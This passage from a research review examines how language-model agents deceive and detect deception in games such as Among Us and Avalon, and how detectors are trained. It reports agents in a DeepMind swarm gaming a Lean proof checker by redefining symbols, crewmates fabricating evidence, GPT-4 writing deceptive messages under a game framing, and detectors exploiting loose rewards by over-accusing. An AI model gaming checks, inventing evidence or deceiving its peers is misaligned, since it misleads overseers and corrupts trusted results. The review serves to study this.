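Agarwal and colleagues propose that as language models become more capable, their ability to deceive grows faster than their ability to detect deception. If they are right, relying on newer models to monitor each other for deception would become less safe over time.

WOLF can't test the idea, because it doesn't compare models of different ability. Kao and colleagues used one model as the player and one as the detector, and Milkowski and Weninger used only Llama 3.2. Of the four studies, only Mirakhor's compares models of different sizes. These are its averages for games in which one model played every role:

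| Models | Detection score | Rise in suspicion of the impostor during a discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, 3–4 billion parameters | 0.80 | 5 points |
| Open-weight, 8 billion | 0.79 | 3 points |
| Open-weight, 26–70 billion | 0.83 | 10 points |
| Closed, smaller | 0.83 | 8 points |
| Closed, larger | 0.84 | 10 points |

Larger models were slightly better at detecting deception, and suspicion of their impostors rose more. If anything, this is the reverse of what Agarwal and colleagues expected.

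Larger models playing the impostor also faced larger models as crewmates, so their deception may have improved without the table showing it. Games between different models partly avoid this problem, and in those games too, detection improved with size among the open-weight models while deception did not. However, the impostor chose from three prepared lies, which gave more capable models little chance to invent better ones, and the crewmates received automatic lie alerts, which real detectors lack.

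Evidence on the other side is no stronger. Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier research on Among Us in which models trained to reason step by step were better at deceiving than at detecting. But that research rated deception by who won, and Mirakhor's results show that a win reveals little about deception. The hypothesis remains open, and the one direct comparison provides slight evidence against it.

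### Are models worse than people, or too trusting?

Human performance is a low baseline for comparison. In the standard meta-analysis, published by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo in 2006, people told lies from truths with an average accuracy of about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Comparing WOLF's players with this requires correcting for WOLF's high share of deceptive statements. The players caught 57% of the deceptive statements and accepted 56% of the honest ones, so their accuracy on an even mix would be about 57%. This doesn't show that they are better than people, because they could follow a speaker over several rounds, and what counted as deception depended on the speakers' own labels. Kao and colleagues compared people with models as deceivers, but a model did the detecting in both cases. None of the four studies had people and models judge the same transcripts, which a fair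 test would require.

Language models may also be too quick to believe other agents. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier games in which GPT-4 deceived others well but was easy to deceive.

Mirakhor found a specific form of this credulity, in which agents that had only heard an accusation sometimes repeated it as something they had witnessed. For example, an agent might claim to have seen another player climb into a vent, which only impostors can do. This happened in 2.8% of crewmates' statements, and in 0.4% once the software rejected claims about places the speaker had never visited. The rate is low, but each case could do a lot of damage, because a crewmate can repeat an impostor's false accusation as eyewitness testimony, and the group then counts one informant as two.

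Other results point to indiscriminate suspicion. Players in WOLF judged honest statements to be deceptive 44% of the time, and when Wongkamjan and colleagues asked a Llama model to find lies in Diplomacy, it flagged 45% of the honest messages. Models may be suspicious when asked whether someone is lying, but trusting when doing another task. These studies weren't designed to test that explanation, but it would matter in practice because agents are rarely prompted to look for lies during ordinary work.

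### From noticing cheating to stopping it

Google DeepMind observed agents that nobody had assigned a deceptive role. The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* identifies the research as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, dated 3 September 2026.

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical problems to prove in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents had a public message board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a channel for reporting problems. Their instructions said that proofs had to be genuine and that the system would reject attempts to get around the checks.

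In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems. Then one found it could redefine mathematical symbols inside its submission, which turned a hard statement into a trivial one that the automatic checker accepted. Accepted submissions went into the library, where other agents could read the code and copy the trick. Agents also shared it in private messages. Within 27 minutes, they had "solved" the remaining problems.

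Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) gives the researchers' breakdown of how the agents behaved:

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Never noticed the exploit | 62% |
| Refused to use it, and in some cases reported it | 24% |
| Used it deliberately | 9% |
| Resisted at first, then used it | 5% |

The agents that objected had detected rule-breaking, which is often easier than detecting deception. The rule was explicit, and anyone could read the evidence in the library. A fraudulent proof is deceptive if its author means others to take it as genuine, but an agent could identify and reject one by inspecting the code, without working out what its author believed or wanted. Some of the cheating didn't deceive other agents, since those that shared the trick in messages told their peers what they were doing.

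The 62% figure is also not a miss rate, because agents working on their own problems may never have opened a fraudulent proof. Measuring how well the agents detect fraud would require knowing how many of them examined such proofs and how often they accused an honest agent.

Agents that detected a problem did not always act on it. The 5% that first resisted knew the exploit was against the rules but used it after seeing others get ahead, so better detection would not have changed their behaviour. Among the 24% that refused, some kept quiet. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, writes that a quarter of the swarm blew the whistle, but by Infobae's account only some of the agents that refused did so.

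According to The Indian Express, the agents that did act audited suspicious proofs, warned other agents in public and in private, and proposed fixes to the checker. Pplware's *IA da Google aprendeu a fazer batota ao resolver problemas matemáticos* reports that some announced a boycott and refused to submit further solutions until somebody restored the system's integrity. None of these actions removed the fraudulent proofs. Nobody was continuously monitoring the complaints channel, and the agents could not delete entries or penalise anyone.

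Players in a social deduction game can vote a suspect out, but this helps only if enough of them vote for the same player. In Mirakhor's games between different models, crewmates' ratings correlated about as strongly with how far they agreed on a target (0.83) as with how well they detected impostors (0.81). Milkowski and Weninger found that crews were far more likely to win when their discussions led to ejections, while how much they talked made almost no difference.

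The DeepMind researchers recommend giving agents monitored communication channels, along with graduated sanctions and shared rules for applying them. They argue that an agent without a legitimate channel will look for a hidden one. In their experiment, the open channels that spread the exploit also carried the warnings about it. One case study can't show that sanctions would have worked. If agents can penalise each other, their false alarms will also do more harm, and a cheater could accuse an honest agent to get rid of it.

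## Training language models to detect deception

The studies above mostly tested language models without training them to detect deception. The simplest way to improve the models is to prompt them to consider what other agents believe and want.

### Prompting a model to consider other minds

An early method of this kind, *recursive contemplation*, comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*. Their agents ran on ChatGPT and Claude 2 and played Avalon. Before speaking, each agent went through two stages:

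1. *Formulation.* The agent guesses the other players' roles from the game so far. It then privately writes down its thoughts and drafts a statement.
2. *Refinement.* The agent imagines how players on each side would react to the draft, then revises both its thoughts and the draft.

In one game, an evil player proposed replacing a good team member with an evil one for balance. An agent that only reasoned step by step accepted the argument and even concluded that evil players could help a quest succeed. An agent using recursive contemplation rejected the argument.

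Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 83.3% for the method. This fell to 77.8% when they had the agents talk more like people, and to 70.0% when they had them think more like people too. A harder test is to give the deceivers the same method. When both sides reasoned step by step, the good side won 15.0% of games. When both used recursive contemplation, it won 19.4%. (The evil side's figures were 85.0% and 70.6%, so the second pair doesn't add up to 100%.)

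These win rates show that the prompt helped agents play Avalon, but not how much it helped them detect deception. GPT-4 also compared the agents' statements on six qualities, including logic and persuasiveness, and preferred those written with recursive contemplation on all six. None of the six measured how often an agent correctly identified an evil player.

### Creating worked examples

Researchers later used recursive contemplation to write training examples. *AVCORP* presents 250 simplified Avalon games designed to train a detector. Each game has three good players and two evil ones, with no special roles. One good player, the Investigator, tries to find the evil pair. After each quest, the other four players speak once each, and then the Investigator reasons about what it has seen and makes a statement. The games total 1,000 rounds and 5,000 utterances.

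Language models wrote all the dialogue. The researchers assigned each of the other players a skill level and one of 37 tactics. They arranged the tactics in a grid by how a statement relates to the truth and what the speaker wants from it. The table gives one example from each cell.

| | Cooperative (good players only) | Defensive (either side) | Opportunistic (evil players only) | Adversarial (evil players only) |
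|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Sharing evidence | Self-justification | Weaponized candor | Truthful misdirection |
| Framing | Hedging | Half-truth | Cherry-picking | Strategic omission |
| Careless about truth | Over-explaining | Vague filler | Bullshitting | Confusing others |
| False | Honest mistake | Deflection | Reverse accusation | Hard lying |

The grid covers honest error, paltering and bullshit as well as lying, so a detector can't succeed just by looking for false statements. The Investigator sees the dialogue and the record of quests and votes, but not the tactics.

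For every round, the collection includes a *trace*, a structured record of the Investigator's reasoning. It contains:

- two explanations of each player's behaviour, one assuming that the player is good and one assuming that the player is evil, and a choice between them
- a suspicion level for each player, from minimal to extreme
- what each player seems to believe
- for strongly suspected players only, what they seem to want the Investigator to believe
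- the Investigator's public statement
- the players it currently thinks are evil

In the first round of game 60, a two-person quest fails. A good player accuses one of the evil players and gives reasons, and the accused responds with a measured defence. The other good player is unsure. The second evil player changes the subject by promoting itself as a leader for the next quest. In the trace, the Investigator decides that the accused player is probably evil and marks its suspicion as strong. It also infers that the accused player expects the ambiguity to delay an accusation.

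The failed quest alone is weak evidence if the Investigator wasn't on the team. Before the quest, each of the other four players has a 50% chance of being evil. The failure rules out one of the six possible evil pairs. If the remaining five are equally likely, each team member's probability of being evil rises to only 60%. Any stronger suspicion has to come from what the players say. If the Investigator had been on the team, it would have known that its partner was evil, because good players never sabotage a quest.

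GPT-5.4 wrote two candidate traces for each round without knowing the roles. It used recursive contemplation for one and ReAct for the other, repeatedly picking out a piece of evidence and considering what followed from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chose the better trace. By the end of the game, the pair named in the chosen traces was exactly right in 233 of the 250 games (93%). The quest results alone are enough to identify the pair in only 12 games.

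That 93% may overstate how good the reasoning was, because the judge knew the roles and used them to break ties, which occurred in 79% of rounds. But two human annotators who didn't know the roles also reviewed 100 pairs of traces. One agreed with the judge on 96 pairs and the other on 97, so knowing the roles probably had little influence on the judge's choices.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

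The researchers used these examples to train Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They used 225 games for training and 25 for testing. One version of the detector produced only the trace, while another also had to name each player's tactic.

The model first learned to imitate the chosen traces. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote 16 answers to each prompt and a program scored them. Training made the answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. A full run took at most 35 hours on a single graphics processor.

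The choice of rewards in the second stage made a large difference. The original set had five rewards. The first checked that the trace had the right format, and the second that it contained both explanations and a choice for every player. The third checked that each suspicion level was valid and that the evil players had high ones. The fourth checked that the model speculated about players' intentions only when its suspicion was strong, and the fifth was the F1 score of its final accusation.

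A model can earn most of these rewards without identifying anyone. If it marks all four players as extremely suspicious, it earns the full suspicion reward, because every level is valid and both evil players are given a high level. The F1 reward can also favour accusing too many people. Suppose the model is sure of one evil player and thinks the other is equally likely to be either of two people. Naming the first player and one of those two earns an average F1 of 0.75, but naming all three earns 0.8.

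The revised set rewarded the model for correctly choosing between the good and evil explanations. It also replaced the check on suspicion levels with comparisons between each evil player and each good one. Each comparison earns a full point when the model suspects the evil player more, half a point for a tie, and nothing when it suspects the good player more. Marking everyone as extremely suspicious now earns only 0.5. The researchers call this reward "suspicion calibration", but it equals the AUROC for the four players, so it rewards ranking them correctly and doesn't check whether any level matches a probability.

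The table shows the results on the 25 test games for the version that produced only the trace. The trained rows are averages of three runs.

| Training | Games with exactly the right pair named | F1 at the end of the game | Players accused per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| Imitation | 36% | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with original rewards | 33% | 0.78 | 3.0 |
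| Imitation, then reinforcement with revised rewards | 64% | 0.86 | 2.0 |

With the original rewards, reinforcement learning raised F1 but slightly reduced the share of games solved, because the model accused about three of the four players in each round. With the revised rewards, it accused about two and solved nearly twice as many games. Across three runs, the share of games solved ranged from 24% to 44% with the original rewards and from 60% to 68% with the revised ones, so the difference is unlikely to come from one unusual run. But the researchers changed both rewards and tightened the format check at the same time, so it's unclear which change mattered most.

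### Small detector, large rivals

The best detector in *AVCORP* also named tactics and used the revised rewards. On the same 25 games, it matched or beat much larger general-purpose models:

| Detector | Games solved | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained detector | 18 of 25 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 | 0.62 |
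| Qwen3-8B before training, same prompt | 12 of 25 | 0.72 |
| Naming two players at random (expected) | 4.2 of 25 | 0.50 |

Twenty-five games are too few to rank these models with confidence. The 95% interval is about 52% to 86% for a score of 18 out of 25, and about 30% to 67% for 12 out of 25. The researchers also trained the best detector only once, and its score looks strong partly because it is the highest of several on these same games. The result for the version that produced only the trace is more reliable because it averages three runs with the revised rewards. That version solved 16 games on average, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

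The large models may also have been at a disadvantage in long games. Each prompt included the record of only the latest three rounds, so by round five, evidence from the first two survived only in the model's own notes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nine of the ten games that ended in round three but only four of the ten that ended in round five. The best trained detector solved seven and eight. Training may have taught it to pass useful notes to itself, which is a different skill from spotting a lie. (Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused 16 of the games because Anthropic's system took the request for a reasoning trace as an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. It answered once the researchers had asked for a "report" instead.)

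A related flaw in training was that the prompts contained the chosen traces from earlier rounds, whose accusations were often already correct. Copying the previous accusation would solve 18 of the 25 test games. The researchers avoided this leak in the test by giving each detector its own earlier traces. But a detector that has learned to rely on its earlier conclusions will tend to repeat its early mistakes.

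The dialogue may also make deception too easy to recognise. About 86% of the other players' lines use a tactic that only one side was allowed to use. The most skilled evil players could never use a good player's tactic, although a capable deceiver often would. A detector could therefore learn how a language model writes when told to sound manipulative. The test games can't reveal this because the same process created them.

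### Testing on human games

Games between people provide a better check. The researchers tested the detectors on 20 six-player games of Avalon (82 rounds) from an earlier study. Training raised the F1 score across all rounds from 0.43–0.46 to 0.53–0.60.

Most of this gain came from accusing more people. Before training, the version that produced only the trace named 1.2 players per round as evil, although there were always two. After reinforcement learning with the revised rewards, it named 2.1. Its recall rose from 0.37 to 0.62, while its precision fell from 0.63 to 0.58. A detector that accused all five other players in every round would have an F1 of 0.57, about the same as the trained detectors. Only 40% of its accusations would be right, so the trained detectors were better at telling evil players from the others, but they were no better at it than the untrained model.

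Training did not reliably improve exact identification. Before training, the model solved eight of the 20 games with one prompt and four with the other. The trained versions averaged between four and nine, and the best detector from the earlier test solved seven.

Changing the prompt had a larger effect than training. With a minimal explanation of the rules, the detectors trained by reinforcement learning solved 3.4 games on average, compared with 3.0 for the untrained model. A fuller prompt, which explained how to weigh the evidence and how many players to name, raised these averages to 6.6 and 6.0.

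The detector also reasons no further than what a suspect wants the Investigator to believe. A deceiver that can model this reasoning may still be able to exploit it, as Alon and colleagues found for agents with limited depth of reasoning.

### Learning by playing against deceivers

The deceivers in these training games never adapt to the detector. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead had a model with 1.5 billion parameters learn by playing Among Us, without any examples of human discussion. Each game had four crewmates and one impostor. Before the discussion and after every message, the game asked each surviving crewmate whom it would vote for. Training used the answers in two ways:

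- *Listening.* A crewmate's penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the true impostor. Raising *p* from 25% to 50% halves the penalty, from 1.39 to 0.69.
- *Speaking.* The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of *p* over all surviving crewmates. If its message moves two of them from 25% to 50% and leaves the others unchanged, it earns 0.5.

Crewmates trained in both listening and speaking won about twice as many games as crewmates rewarded only for winning and completing tasks. Most of the improvement came from the listening training rather than the speaking reward. Rewarding wins teaches detection poorly because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose. When Sarkar and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to identify impostors and rewarded it only for winning and completing tasks, it forgot the skill and voted at random.

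Next, crewmates and impostors took turns training against each other, and impostors earned the negative of the crewmates' speaking reward. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, which still doesn't measure how accurately they detected impostors. The impostors learned to copy how crewmates made accusations and to accuse someone else in return. Crewmates who hadn't witnessed the murder tended to support other players' claims, so they sometimes helped the impostor.

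A detector can succeed without learning to recognise deception. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent, so only the impostor spoke and everyone voted it out. This produced almost perfect results at first, but an impostor that knew the rule could defeat it by saying nothing. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such conventions by including a non-learning crewmate in each game.

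Training by play exposes a detector to deceivers that respond to it, which the Avalon collection can't do, but the collection produces explicit reasons that a person can check. Training with either method requires knowing who the deceivers are, and that information is scarce outside games.

### Does training a detector also train a deceiver?

Being able to tell what another agent believes helps both a detector and a deceiver. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2026) tests how closely this ability is tied to deception. In its task, an attacker tries to learn a secret from a defender, such as which team an employee works in. The attacker may already know part of the answer, such as the employee's division. The defender isn't told what the attacker knows, and has to lead the attacker to a false answer without making it suspicious.

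The defender was Qwen3-14B, trained with a reward for fooling the attacker, a reward for correctly estimating what the attacker knew at the start, or both. The table gives the share of conversations in which the defender succeeded at each task. The figures for fooling the attacker cover only the harder cases, in which the attacker had some prior knowledge.

| Reward | Fooled the attacker | Correctly estimated its knowledge |
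|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| Fooling only | 34.4% | 49.0% |
| Correct estimates only | 40.6% | 53.3% |
| Both | 42.4% | 58.7% |

Rewarding only correct estimates tripled the rate of successful deception, and rewarding only deception improved the estimates. The defender trained with both rewards fooled the attacker more often than Gemini 3 Pro did (34.4%), even though Gemini was prompted to reason about the attacker's beliefs.

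This experiment is the most direct evidence that training a model to understand other agents can make it a better deceiver. But the defender was prompted to deceive in every condition, and it practised estimating beliefs while deceiving. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the training would make an honest agent start deceiving.

The task also doesn't test whether the defender can detect deception. Xiao and colleagues have the defender assume that the other party is hostile, and treat distinguishing harmless users from malicious ones as a separate problem. Their closest test uses an attacker that bluffs by pretending to know things it doesn't. Defenders trained against the ordinary attacker correctly estimated what the bluffing attacker knew in at most 34.7% of conversations, up from 22.7% without training. Training a defender against the bluffing attacker raised its success at fooling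 that attacker from 19.8% to 34.4% in the harder cases, but its estimates of the attacker's knowledge were right only 25.3% of the time. An agent can therefore become much better at deceiving while remaining poor at detecting another agent's bluff.

The crewmates in Among Us sometimes made up evidence to convince others to vote out the true impostor, although nobody had told them to deceive. The speaking reward encourages this because it depends on whether a message moves listeners towards the right conclusion, not on whether the message is true. If a crewmate knows that it didn't see what it describes, it is deceiving its teammates about the evidence, even if it is right about the impostor. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and recommend training for truthfulness.

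Recursive contemplation can also help agents either detect deception or deceive others. Wang and colleagues found that the refinement stage, in which an agent considers how others will take its words, helped more when the agent played an evil role. They also found that GPT-4 refused a direct request for deceptive content but wrote a deceptive message using the same logic when the request was part of an Avalon game. A model's refusal to deceive on request is therefore weak evidence about whether it will deceive when playing a role.

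*AVCORP* argues that its traces don't teach deception because they always take the Investigator's side and never plan a lie. It acknowledges that a model could learn to imitate the deceptive dialogue, which the researchers released with labels for the tactics. The argument about the traces needs testing, because they teach a model to infer what others believe, and rewarding that kind of inference improved deception in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. A direct test would have the trained detector play an evil role and compare its success with the untrained model's.

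A detector can be built only to classify messages, like the one Wongkamjan and colleagues made for Diplomacy, so that it can't compose a lie itself. But a deceiver that can run the detector without limit can keep rewriting a lie until the detector no longer flags it.
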